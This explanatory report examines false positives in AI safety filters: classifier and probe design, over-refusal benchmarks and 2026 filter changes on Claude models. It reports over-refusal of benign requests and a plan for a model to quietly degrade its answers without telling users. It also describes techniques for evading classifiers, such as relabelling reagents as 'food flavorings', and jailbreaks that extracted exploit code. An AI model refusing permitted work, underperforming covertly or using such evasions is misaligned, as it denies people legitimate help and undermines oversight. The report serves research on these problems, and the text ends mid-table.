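# Can AI safety filters reject a model's own legitimate output? False positives and feedback loops in self-evaluation

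## What is checked, and what counts as a misfire

AI safety filters examine what people ask of an AI system and what the system produces, and block material that the operator's rules forbid. A filter can be separate software, often a classifier that scores text for danger. A system can also use self-evaluation, in which a language model judges text that it, or another copy of it, has just written. This report uses "checker" for both. Checkers let through some material that the rules forbid and reject some that the rules allow.

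In October 2023, users saw Microsoft's Bing Image Creator block its own images. Microsoft had just moved the tool to DALL-E 3, an image model from OpenAI, and had tightened the filters after people made pictures such as Mickey Mouse carrying out the September 11 attacks. The tool had a "Surprise Me" button, which generated an image that the system chose. In Windows Central's *Bing Dall-E 3 image creation was great for a few days*, Jez Corden wrote that the filters sometimes blocked these images too, and that he could reproduce the fault "roughly 30% of the time". TechRadar's *Microsoft reins in Bing AI’s Image Creator* also described the tool creating an image and then immediately censoring it, but that article relied on Corden and a Reddit post. According to Neowin's *Microsoft is looking into some aggressive content filtering in Bing Image Creator*, Mikhail Parakhin, then head of Windows,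 replied "Hmm. This is weird - checking" when asked about the aggressive blocking.

Corden did not report the number of clicks, and neither outlet established whether the filter had blocked a hidden prompt or the finished picture. Image models sometimes draw things their operators forbid, so some of the blocks may have been right. But it seems unlikely that nearly a third of the pictures from a button meant for idle fun broke Microsoft's rules.

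The web publishing system Drupal has an add-on that sends pages to a language model for translation. One line of the default prompt, written by the add-on's developers, told the model to ignore any later attempt to trick it. The bug report *Default prompt flagged with content violation* records that a content filter treated this line as a violation, and that translation worked again once the reporter deleted it.

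Safety filters do reject legitimate output from the systems they guard. Whether these errors compound depends on what the system does next. If it shows an apology and stops, only one answer is lost. If it carries the verdict into a rewrite, the rest of a conversation or a training set, the long-run share of benign items rejected can rise above the share that a single check rejects. This rise is called amplification, and repeating a check does not automatically cause it.

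### From request to delivery

Suppose a developer pastes a function from a web server into a chatbot, explains that over-long input crashes it, and asks for a repair.

A filter usually checks the request before the model does anything. Google advises developers to filter both inputs and outputs, and Microsoft's *Work with OpenAI content filtering in a .NET app* describes a filter that checks both. If the input check stops the request, the model never writes the repair. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a way to intervene without blocking the request. When a classifier flags a possible attempt to produce malware or spam, Anthropic can add instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that a model reads before the user's words. A developer with a legitimate request might then get a vaguer answer, which a count of refusals would miss.

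Next the model generates its reply. The model itself may decline, because it learned in training to avoid certain requests and this one resembles them.

If the model does start writing, another checker may screen the text as it is produced. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* warns developers that a classifier's refusal can arrive before any output or partway through it, and tells them to discard any text already received, even if it is half of a correct repair. Other systems score the answer only once it is complete, so a misfire loses the whole text.

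The product around a model may add its own rules, so output can also be lost at delivery, the last stage. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) put 100 sensitive statements to Gemini and ChatGPT in October 2025, through the websites and through the programming interfaces (APIs) that developers use. GPT-4o, acting as judge, rated 18% of each product's website answers as moderated, against 9% of Gemini's API answers and 13% of ChatGPT's. The size of the gap is uncertain because GPT-4o's verdicts on moderation matched those of the human annotators only a little better than chance. These percentages are also not error rates, since some of the statements asked for help with violence and a refusal was the right reply.

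The distinction between a separate filter and self-evaluation is not sharp. Anthropic builds its classifiers from prompted or fine-tuned Claude models, so a filter can be related to the model it checks. A filter can also block self-evaluation. Lipphardt and colleagues wanted to use Gemini as a second judge of answers that included its own, but it blocked every attempt, citing safety.

### Misfires, rates and thresholds

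A misfire is a false positive, in which a checker rejects benign output. Output is benign if the operator's stated policy allows it, whatever words it contains. Corden mentioned a user who asked Bing for a cat with a cowboy hat and boots and was locked out. Microsoft's content policy for the tool forbids deception and activity that significantly harms people, and the request involved neither.

The table sorts 10,000 outputs by what they are and what the checker does with them. The counts are invented for illustration.

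| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Benign output (9,900)** | Correct acceptance: 9,801 | Misfire (false positive): 99 |
| **Harmful output (100)** | Miss (false negative): 10 | Correct catch: 90 |

The false-positive rate is the share of benign items that the checker rejects, here 99 out of 9,900, or 1%. Recall is the share of harmful items that it catches, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. Both figures look respectable, and yet 99 of the 189 rejections are wrong. When nearly everything people ask for is harmless, a small false-positive rate can still make most refusals mistaken ones. (Measured rates for real filters vary a great deal with the test.)

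Many classifiers give each text a score, and the operator picks a threshold above which the system rejects the text. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-positive rate, unless the scores separate harmful from benign text perfectly. Google therefore describes setting the threshold as choosing which error to tolerate. Microsoft seems to have knowingly accepted false positives in Image Creator. A spokesperson told 404 Media that the tool "may block prompts that could be harmful even if not perceived that way".

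When the input check blocks a request, the model produces no output to label, so a tester has to judge the request instead and assume that the model would have given it an ordinary answer.

### Legitimate by whose rules

The definition ties "benign" to a stated policy, so a filter can enforce a bad rule with perfect accuracy. Chinese law requires generated content to reflect "core socialist values" (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025, *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*). A Chinese chatbot that suppresses a true account of the Tiananmen Square massacre is therefore probably working as its operator intends. One can object to the suppression as censorship, but it does not count as a misfire under this definition.

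Policies also change, sometimes without notice. Dai and colleagues repeatedly asked models to reproduce Wikipedia text on 421 social issues, and refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9% across systems. GPT-5 flagged less than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic, consistent with what OpenAI had announced. In early September 2025, GPT-5 also began refusing text about medication abortion, which OpenAI had not announced. Those refusals look like misfires under the stated policy, but they were not misfires if OpenAI had changed its rules without saying so.

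Even a fixed policy requires the checker to interpret it. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of how language models moderate reclaimed slurs, points out that rules written in ordinary language cannot foresee every case, so the model applying them has to resolve ambiguities as they arise.

A chemistry homework answer that balances the equation for the decomposition of ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser also used in explosives, is benign under a policy that forbids help with making weapons. A checker that rejects it has reacted to the name of the substance. The judgement gets harder as the answer gets more practical, and a short written policy is unlikely to specify exactly where an explanation turns into instructions. Some operators deliberately block harmless material close to a dangerous subject as a safety margin. Such a rejection is intended, but it still counts as a misfire if the published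 policy allows the text.

The developer's repair is a harder case, because an attacker can learn from a patch where the vulnerability was. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, argue that bans on broad topics restrict legitimate defenders too much, and that a policy should weigh how much a text would help an attack against how much it would help a defence. Under such a policy, the patch passes easily. A small program that triggers the crash, which the developer may well want for testing the patch, is closer to what the policy would refuse. A checker that rejects this program is right if the policy forbids all working exploits, but may be misfiring if the policy weighs harms against benefits. Anthropic acknowledges that benign cybersecurity work can trigger its cyber classifier, and asks users on a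 support page to report legitimate security work that keeps getting blocked.

The history essay differs from both because it does contain the words the policy is about, but quotes them for an acceptable purpose. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services, found that they both over-moderate and under-moderate text about social groups. In the Weizenbaum Institute's *Lost in Content Moderation*, a researcher on the audit warned that flagging counter-speech as offensive can push the targets of hatred out of a discussion. If the policy exempts quotation for education or criticism, rejecting the essay is plainly a misfire. If the policy bans "hateful content" without mentioning quotation, many people would still call the rejection a misfire, but the stated rules don't settle the matter. Any error rate computed on such texts then depends on what the labeller thought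 the policy ought to mean.

### Blocked, refused or withdrawn

Back at the screen, the developer sees an apology where the repair should be. At least three different events could have put it there.

A separate filter may have stopped the exchange, in which case the answering model had no part in the decision and may have been halfway through writing a good patch. Or the model itself may have declined a benign request. This is over-refusal, and the remedy is to change the training or the system prompt, since adjusting a filter's threshold would have no effect.

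Some answers disappear after they are displayed. Fortune (2025) reported that when users asked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek about Tiananmen Square, it began typing out information about the massacre, then deleted it and displayed a stock apology. DW saw a factual answer about Taiwan's legal status replaced after a few seconds with "Let's talk about something else." An output filter that checks text after it is displayed would produce this effect, but so would a model that evaluates its own answer and retracts it. The boilerplate wording, which is much the same whatever the subject, suggests a filter, but a user cannot confirm that from the screen.

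The wording of a refusal is generally a poor guide to whether the model or a filter produced it. Google notes that most popular chatbots replace a blocked output with a canned sentence along the lines of "I am a language model, I can't help you with this request", which reads like a refusal the model wrote. Developers who use an API get more information. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a classifier's intervention carries the stop reason "refusal", a failed input check returns an error code, and a refusal by the model arrives as ordinary text. This is inconsistent with an Anthropic billing guide, in which classifier blocks and the model's own refusals share the "refusal" label and are distinguished by a category field that identifies the classifier but can be empty.

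Early research on the problem looked only at the model's response. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) built *XSTest* to test for what they called exaggerated safety. It has 250 safe questions of ten types, all worded like dangerous ones. Some use words with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), and others involve violence in a video game or ask about fictional people's private data. Another 200 questions are unsafe near-copies with the harmless element removed, so that killing a Python process becomes killing a person. Without them, a model that answered everything would get a perfect score.

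The researchers read every response and classified it as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal, which covers replies that scold the user but still answer. Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. Without that prompt, the figures fell to 14% and 15.6%. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%, mostly questions about fictional characters' private details. Röttger and colleagues attribute the pattern to lexical overfitting, an excessive sensitivity to particular words. The Llama 2 results only partly support this explanation, because removing the system prompt more than halved full refusals even though the questions stayed the same.

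XSTest now triggers few false refusals. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran it on six production models in August 2026, and they wrote refusals to between 0.4% and 2.8% of the safe questions. Newer collections of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts still trigger many. On one of them, FalseReject, the same models refused between 15.2% and 45.2% of the prompts.

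Many tests since XSTest have automated the reading of replies, and so count different kinds of events together. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) counts over-refusal on XSTest by searching for typical refusal phrases, but a match doesn't show what produced the phrase. Phrase matching can also miscount refusals. Across Jordan's full prompt collection, which included harmful requests, matching the opening words gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, while judges who read the full replies found 20.9%, because the model often opened with a refusal and then answered. For Claude Opus 5, matching undercounted refusals, at 7.0% against the judges' 11.5%. Some studies deliberately count filter blocks as refusals. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) did this when Microsoft's Azure filter stopped a prompt before OpenAI's o4-mini could respond, but added a separate flag to show that the provider's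 filter had blocked it.

Counting blocked attempts as failures can change a model's result completely. *EnigmaForge* (Eisner, 2026) gave 25 models harmless logic puzzles hidden in invented letters and receipts. Provider filters blocked Claude Fable 5.1 on 585 of 600 attempts, and the model scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on the 14 that produced an answer. A leaderboard that counted the blocks as failures would have ranked it last because of the filters rather than its ability to solve the puzzles.

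Jordan separated the classifier's blocks from the model's own refusals by reading the technical data that each API returns with a reply. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of 1,319 prompts that its makers labelled benign, a classifier blocked Opus 5 on 17.4% and the model itself refused a further 6.2%. The classifier thus accounted for 73.7% of what would have been counted in an ordinary test as the model's over-refusal. The benign labels aren't based on Anthropic's policy, so Anthropic may want some of those blocks. Inspect, a testing tool published by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), records a classifier's decline under its own stop reason, along with the policy category where there is one, so other testers could make the same separation.

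## How separate filters block benign text, and how often

In Jordan's test of Claude Opus 5, a separate classifier accounted for most of the refusals on prompts labelled benign. The best-documented classifiers of this kind are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are designed to stop Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's researchers have described two generations of these classifiers in enough detail to show how harmless text can trigger them.

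### From a score to a block

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, started from a list of plain-language rules called a constitution. One version permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids purifying restricted chemicals. A language model wrote requests and answers to fit each rule, and the researchers trained two classifiers on these and on translated, paraphrased and disguised copies. The input classifier scores the request, and the output classifier scores the answer without seeing the request.

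Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. After each token t_k, the output classifier estimates p(y = 1 | t₁, …, t_k), the probability that the full answer will be harmful given the tokens so far. The label y is 1 if the full answer is harmful and 0 if it is harmless, and training penalises each estimate for differing from y. The system cuts the answer off once an estimate passes the threshold.

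An answer that has been cut off can't resume, so its highest score at any point determines whether it is stopped. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained the classifier partly on the running maximum of its scores. Long answers are more likely to be stopped by mistake, because a single high score in a two-thousand-token explanation of fertiliser chemistry cuts off everything after it, however low the other scores are.

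An output classifier also cannot detect when a request has given a word a new meaning. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who told the model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", so that the answer looked innocent on its own. The paper's replacement is an exchange classifier, which scores the request alone, then scores the answer together with the request as each batch of tokens arrives. People paid to attack the system found fewer than half as many serious weaknesses per attempt, but the checks cost about 50% more to run.

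A probe needs much less computation. As a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the model uses to work out the next token. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights, adds them up and converts the total into a probability: p = σ(w·a + b), where a is the list of activations, w and b are learned, and σ maps any number to the range 0 to 1. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. It is still a separate checker, because the model isn't prompted to evaluate its own text. A single token can produce a stray high score, so Cunningham and colleagues averaged the scores over 16 tokens during training, and in use they keep a running average that gives recent tokens more weight.

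The final system in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* has two stages. A probe first scores every exchange. If its score passes a first threshold, the system sends the exchange to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 and combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier. Only the combined score can lead to a refusal.

The first stage can therefore tolerate more false positives. During a month of real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, while the full system flagged 0.05%, or fewer than one in a hundred of those escalated. If the probe had refused exchanges by itself at the same threshold, it would have blocked about one in eighteen.

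### What sets a filter off

Some false positives come from alarming words in harmless contexts, a pattern that XSTest measures in chatbots. Guard models still make these errors. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports a false-positive rate of 4.00% for a new guard model on XSTest, in a test that covered only requests.

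The answer often makes clear what an ambiguous question meant. A reply to a question about killing a Python process, for example, will mention terminals and process numbers. In *PGuard*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a filter from Alibaba that reads the activations of the model it protects, much as Anthropic's probe does. Its six variants (three designs on each of two language models) flagged 10.1% to 17.8% of XSTest's harmless requests, but only 1.4% to 2.4% of harmless responses.

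Judging the response doesn't always reduce false positives, though. On OR-Bench, one PGuard variant flagged 2.2% of harmless requests and 6.5% of harmless responses. An older guard model, PolyGuard, flagged 3.8% of XSTest's requests and 21.8% of its responses.

A classifier may also inherit excessive caution from the model it is built on. Sharma and colleagues got worse results when they built classifiers from a safety-trained version of Claude than when they used the raw model. They suggest that safety training teaches a broader idea of harm than the constitution does. For example, a model might learn to treat any discussion of explosives as harmful when the classifier's rules cover only chemical weapons.

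Streaming adds a different problem because the filter has to judge a fragment before its context arrives. Two answers might open with the same sentence about the heat that ammonium nitrate gives off as it decomposes, after which one balances the equation and the other gives instructions for a bomb. The opening is harmless in both, but the second answer is labelled "harmful", and ordinary training applies that label to every position in the answer. If the two kinds of answer are equally common, training pushes the score for the shared opening towards 0.5. The filter could then block the answer after its first sentence, even for a student who only wanted the equation.

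Cunningham and colleagues changed the training penalty to deal with this. The new penalty gives very little weight to positions where the probe's score is low, so the probe can rate the shared opening as harmless even when harm follows. It heavily penalizes a confident alarm anywhere in a harmless answer. Combined with the averaging, this let the fewest attacks through at a fixed refusal rate of 0.1%. The result measures attacks caught, but a designer could presumably trade some of that gain for fewer false positives.

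The PGuard variants that keep a memory of earlier tokens flagged 4.2% to 4.5% of harmless responses, averaged over XSTest and OR-Bench, while those that judge each position separately flagged 6.4% to 7.1%. But a filter that waited until the meaning was clear would let users read more harmful text. Of the harmful responses that PGuard caught, 86.3% crossed its threshold within the first tenth of the text.

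Technical text can be too hard for the classifier to judge. Sharma and colleagues ran their classifiers on chemistry questions from two exam collections, MMLU and the much harder, graduate-level GPQA. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of the MMLU questions and 26.05% of the GPQA questions. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these errors while catching the same share of attacks, which suggests that much of the problem is the classifiers' limited ability, though advanced chemistry may also be closer to weapons chemistry.

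Finally, designers choose thresholds to catch attacks, and those thresholds also block harmless text. The first prototype, which Anthropic tuned for robustness and opened to paid attackers, refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. A later version with better training refused about 1.74%. For the chemical-weapons classifiers, Sharma and colleagues searched for the pair of thresholds that caught the most attacks while keeping false positives under set limits. The generous limit for OR-Bench allowed a false-positive rate up to 5 percentage points above that of the unguarded system.

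The rules can also include a safety margin. The input classifier's instructions require it to flag any attempt to teach the model a cipher or a new language, regardless of the message's content, because attackers use codes to hide requests. That rule covers a teacher who explains a substitution cipher and asks for a puzzle that uses it.

### Measured rates

The share of harmless text that a filter blocks depends heavily on the material. The table lists the main figures and what each filter judged.

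| Source | Test material | Judged | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | 5,000 Claude.ai conversations | Requests and responses, separately | 0.38 points more than without the classifiers |
| Sharma and colleagues | 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat | Requests and responses, separately | 3.4%, beyond the model's own refusals |
| Sharma and colleagues | MMLU chemistry | Exam questions | 1.50% |
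| Sharma and colleagues | GPQA chemistry | Exam questions | 26.05% |
| Cunningham and colleagues | A month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic | Exchanges | 0.05% |
| Lin and colleagues | Alpaca | Responses | 0.14% to 0.24% |
| Lin and colleagues | WildChat | Responses | 4.43% to 5.44% |
| Lin and colleagues | Alpaca and WildChat, averaged | Responses | 2.32% to 2.80% |
| Lin and colleagues | Alpaca and WildChat, averaged | Requests | 3.69% to 5.05% |

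The 0.38-point figure comes from a random sample of 5,000 conversations by free and paying users, which Sharma and colleagues used to compare Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without the chemical-weapons classifiers. Because 0.38% of 5,000 is only 19 conversations, the true figure could easily be 0.2 or 0.5. Anthropic later said the increase was on harmless queries, although nobody had sorted the sample into harmless and harmful conversations. That description is probably close to right, since people rarely ask a chatbot about chemical weapons.

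The average block rate over all traffic understates how often some users are blocked. In WildChat conversations about chemistry, the classifiers blocked nearly as many as Claude refused by itself (3.6%). Claude selected these conversations for their subject, so a few may have deserved to be blocked, but a chemistry student is clearly blocked more often than someone planning a holiday.

The cascade's 0.05% rate comes from a shadow deployment between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. In a shadow deployment, a system normally scores live traffic without acting on it. Cunningham and colleagues report the rate as a share of all queries, while Anthropic's summary reports it as the refusal rate on harmless queries, down 87% from the original system. The rate applies to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and one family of weapons, so it is little evidence about later filters such as those on Claude Fable 5.

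The 87% figure also overstates the cascade's effect. Cunningham and colleagues list a version of the older design, with separate input and output classifiers, that refused only 0.073% of production traffic. The exchange classifier alone refused 0.038%, less than the final cascade did. If the traffic was comparable, most of the drop came before the cascade, from changes such as retraining or new thresholds. The cascade's clearest advantage over the exchange classifier is that it needs about a fortieth of the computing. The probe may have made things slightly worse for scientists, since in separate tests it flagged more benign scientific requests than the external classifiers did.

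PGuard's average of 2.32% to 2.80% also needs care, because it combines two very different collections and matches the rate for neither. Alpaca consists mostly of simple instructions with model-written answers, and PGuard stopped about one response in 500. WildChat is a log of real requests to ChatGPT, and there PGuard stopped about one in 20. Lin and colleagues count WildChat as benign traffic, but real chats probably include some material that a policy would forbid, so some of those blocks were probably correct.

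The fiftyfold gap between PGuard and Anthropic's cascade does not mean PGuard is fifty times worse, because PGuard covers 29 categories of risk, including insults and unqualified medical advice, and so applies to far more ordinary conversation than a policy about weapons. Comparisons between guard models often leave out responses. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, produced in partnership with NVIDIA, tested 7,232 prompts and no responses, so its rankings show little about how the same models would treat legitimate output.

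### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a false-positive rate of 0.05% can leave most flags wrong. If 100 of a million outputs are harmful, a filter with 95% recall catches 95 of them. At that false-positive rate, it also flags about 500 of the 999,900 benign outputs, so only 95 of about 595 flags, or 16%, are correct.

At a false-positive rate of 0.38%, the same filter flags about 3,800 benign outputs and the same 95 harmful ones. Its recall is unchanged, but only 2.4% of its flags are correct.

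The number of harmful outputs in this example is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. At the lower rate, about two-thirds of the flags would be correct with 1,000 harmful outputs per million, but only about 2% with 10. The example also treats Anthropic's figures as false-positive rates, but the 0.05% is the share of all traffic flagged. If 95 of every 500 flags were correct, the false-positive rate would be closer to 0.04%.

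When most flags are wrong, each one is worth checking again. Lin and colleagues tried this with a separate guard model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. PGuard had flagged 0.215% of Alpaca responses. The second model reviewed only those and upheld about a quarter, leaving 0.056% (16 responses) blocked. But a second check can't recover what the first stage missed. In a test on responses to attack prompts, recall was 86.4% with or without it.

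### Correct pictures, missing numbers

All of these filters stop an answer outright. *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (Richter, April 2026) raises the possibility that a filter might instead remove part of it. Richter put 73 benign science questions to ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and some of them to Meta's Muse Spark. The questions covered many subjects besides biology, from crystals to food. Richter judged the finished responses by counting the numbers in them, such as times and temperatures, assuming that a good answer would contain some.

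ChatGPT's text answers to more than half the questions contained no countable numbers. Yet 92% of its answers included images, which were often correct and more informative than the text. Richter concludes that some process probably stripped the text after the model generated it.

The mismatch between the picture and the text suggests that an output filter removed details from the text. If the model had avoided the details from the start, or an input filter had blocked the question, the picture should have lacked them too. The picture was correct, so some part of the system had the information. A filter that reads only text would have left the details in the image.

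There are other explanations. The pictures could come from an image search or a separate image model, in which case they show nothing about what the language model first wrote. ChatGPT may have learned to keep its prose short and leave the details to the picture. Richter also deliberately avoided asking for numbers, so an answer without them wasn't necessarily censored. One of ChatGPT's zeros was for a question about the strength of steel, which a safety filter would have no obvious reason to censor.

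Proof would require the text from before and after the supposed filter. A log from OpenAI would settle the question, and a recording of the text as it streamed might help if deletions were visible. Answers to the same questions through the API would be weaker evidence, because the website may give the model different instructions.

Other parts of the study show clearer signs of misfires. Claude refused three of the 73 questions, all about storing protein samples or growing bacteria. In a smaller second set, Claude and Meta blocked four prompts without explanation, and Richter suspects that single words triggered the blocks. It is unclear whether a filter was involved and, if so, whether it judged the request or the response.

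### Training on harmless twins

If a filter reacts to the wrong feature, one remedy is to train it on harmless examples that share the feature. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, tested this on probes that detect prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker plants in material an AI agent will read, such as an email. These probes check what the agent's tools return to it, not users' requests or the model's responses.

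Probes are usually trained on conversations that contain an attack. The moment when the agent reads the planted text is labelled positive, and all other moments are labelled negative. Attacks in this data tend to arrive at predictable points and make the tool's output longer, so a probe can do well without recognising an attack. Kale and Vishwanath showed this with a classifier that used only seven numbers about position and length. On applications it had trained on, it scored between 0.96 and 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

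They then built a "clean twin" for each attack, which was the same moment in the same task without the planted text. Standard probes flagged a median of 80% of these twins across six models. When the researchers added clean twins and other matched examples to the training data, the median fell to 17%. A better classifier trained on the old data flagged 59% of the twins, so the new examples account for the drop from 59% to 17%.

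Closely matched examples reduced false alarms more. Adding clean twins alone cut false alarms on twins from 57% to 22%, while adding the same number of clean moments from other points in the conversations cut them only to 45%. Kale and Vishwanath also wrote harmless notices in the format of an attack. Standard probes flagged a median of 98% of these notices, and the retrained ones flagged 11%.

In familiar applications, with a threshold set on normal traffic, the retrained probes flagged a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, compared with 79% for the standard probes. In new applications, false alarms on twins fell from 70% to 6%, but at the default threshold the share of plain-text attacks the probes caught also fell, from 95% to 58%. Some of the apparent improvement in new applications came from the probes giving everything lower scores.

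All of this comes from one simulated test environment, and tool outputs differ from answers to a chemistry student. Still, the same data helped a simple text filter with no access to activations, cutting its false alarms on look-alikes from 81% to 4%. Similarly, Sharma and colleagues found that adding examples of permitted topics, including harmless chemistry, improved attack detection by more than 40% in classifiers that screen requests and responses, apparently because the classifiers learned more precisely where the boundary lay. In early experiments, the researchers also reduced false positives by retraining with new permitted categories wherever a previous version had blocked too much.

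### Judging the answer to come

Another remedy is to intervene only if the model is about to produce something harmful, however dangerous the request looks. In *Safe Responses Matter*, Li and Zhan (2026) built a guard of this kind, OutGuard, for models that take both images and text. As the model generates, small classifiers use activations from several of its layers to predict whether the output will be harmful, and OutGuard goes with the majority. Li and Zhan labelled the training examples by the model's actual output, so a dangerous request counted as safe if the model answered it with a refusal or a warning.

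On Li and Zhan's main test, OutGuard blocked 7.5% of safe outputs from one model, LLaVA, and 6.3% from another, Qwen 3.5, while existing guards blocked between 62% and 100%. The labels made a large difference for one existing detector, which blocked 62.5% of LLaVA's safe outputs in its original form but only 11.2% after Li and Zhan retrained it with their data and labels. Retraining also raised the share of harmful outputs it missed from 0.3% to 9.5%, compared with 5.5% for OutGuard.

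These numbers probably overstate the benefit to users. Li and Zhan count the model's own refusals as safe outputs, so a guard that blocks a bomb-making request can be marked wrong if the model would have refused anyway, even though the user gets a refusal either way.

XSTest is a better test of the benefit because its safe questions should be answered. Li and Zhan generated a matching picture for each one, and OutGuard refused 58.4% of the questions with LLaVA and 63.2% with Qwen. The best existing guards refused 71% and 78%, respectively. The benign examples in OutGuard's training data were ordinary questions about photographs, which rarely sound dangerous. The obvious next experiment would be to add harmless questions that do sound dangerous, as Kale and Vishwanath did with their look-alikes.

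## The filters on Claude Fable 5 in 2026

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately blocked a large amount of harmless text and said so publicly. It then loosened the filters in stages and published figures for several of the changes, which makes Fable 5 the best-documented case of over-blocking in a widely used product.

### From launch to Fable 5.1

Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted partners because it is so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. To release the model to everyone, Anthropic added classifiers. Its launch post of 9 June listed three areas the classifiers covered: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's answers. When a classifier fires, the user sees a notice and the older, less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead,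 which Anthropic calls a fallback.

Anthropic's apps fall back to Opus automatically. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, developers who use the API get a block and a stated reason by default, and have to set up the switch to Opus themselves. The same false positive may therefore give an app user a somewhat worse answer but leave a developer's customer with no answer.

Anthropic estimated that fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure includes correct blocks and counts sessions, which can contain many requests, so it isn't a false-positive rate. If every session had 20 requests, each with the same independent chance of a block, blocks in 5% of sessions would mean that about 0.26% of requests were blocked. Real blocks are probably concentrated among certain users, so a biologist might hit one every day even if a novelist never does.

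The system card also disclosed a fourth restriction, on help with building frontier language models. Fable 5 would answer these requests less well without telling the user. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepted the visible filters as frustrating but consistent, but objected that a model that gets worse without notice can't be trusted. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Anthropic reversed this plan the day after launch. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, quoted the company's apology for making "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests of this type now visibly fall back to Opus. Under the original plan, the loss of quality would not have appeared in any count of blocks or fallbacks.

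On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that many weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

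Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, the classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how much more often.

The biology filter changed next. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 7 August 2026) says the company intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts for comments, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, lab results and textbook biology should now usually reach Fable 5, while those about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to an Opus model, by then Opus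 5. If nearly every biology question fell back in June, roughly one in seven of the same questions would still fall back after an 85% cut, though Anthropic intends to block some of those.

Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* promised users of Claude Code, its programming agent, about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session than under the previous filters on Fable 5. Part of that drop comes from a rule change, because Anthropic had started to let Fable search source code for vulnerabilities. The 60% figure may also overstate the improvement since launch, which is smaller if "previous" means the stricter version introduced in July.

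A test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 comes closer to measuring accuracy. Anthropic took cybersecurity-related traffic from earlier models and had a language model pick out the sessions that were purely defensive. Fable 5.1's filters blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5's, but more than Opus 5's. In a separate test, Fable 5.1's filters caught essentially all the harmful examples, so there was no visible loss of recall, though a test with a near-perfect score can't reveal a small one.

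### The safety margin

Anthropic's diagrams show requests on a line from clearly benign to clearly harmful. An ideal filter would start blocking where danger begins. Anthropic's filter starts earlier, so a request "has to look very clearly safe" to get through. The safety margin is the range of probably harmless requests this blocks, and Anthropic made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

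The margin protects against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a filter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier scores harmful requests at 0.7 or more and that clever wording can lower a score by 0.2. With a threshold of 0.7, a disguised attack that scores 0.5 gets through. A threshold of 0.5 stops it, but also blocks every harmless request that scores between 0.5 and 0.7. An attacker who barely gets past the lower threshold usually gets only harmless material.

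Anthropic puts the Amazon technique in this category, saying it unlocked routine defensive work. So Anthropic had blocked a low-risk task as a precaution, researchers got around the block, and the government responded with export controls. Anthropic then blocked the task more thoroughly, which caused more false alarms for people debugging their own code. A margin is supposed to make small breaches unimportant, but this only works if outsiders agree that they are. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale on which a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new gets the lowest rating.

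Whether a block inside the margin counts as a misfire is disputable. In a later post on its cyber safeguards, Anthropic sorted security work into four groups:

| Group | Examples | What Fable 5's filters were meant to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
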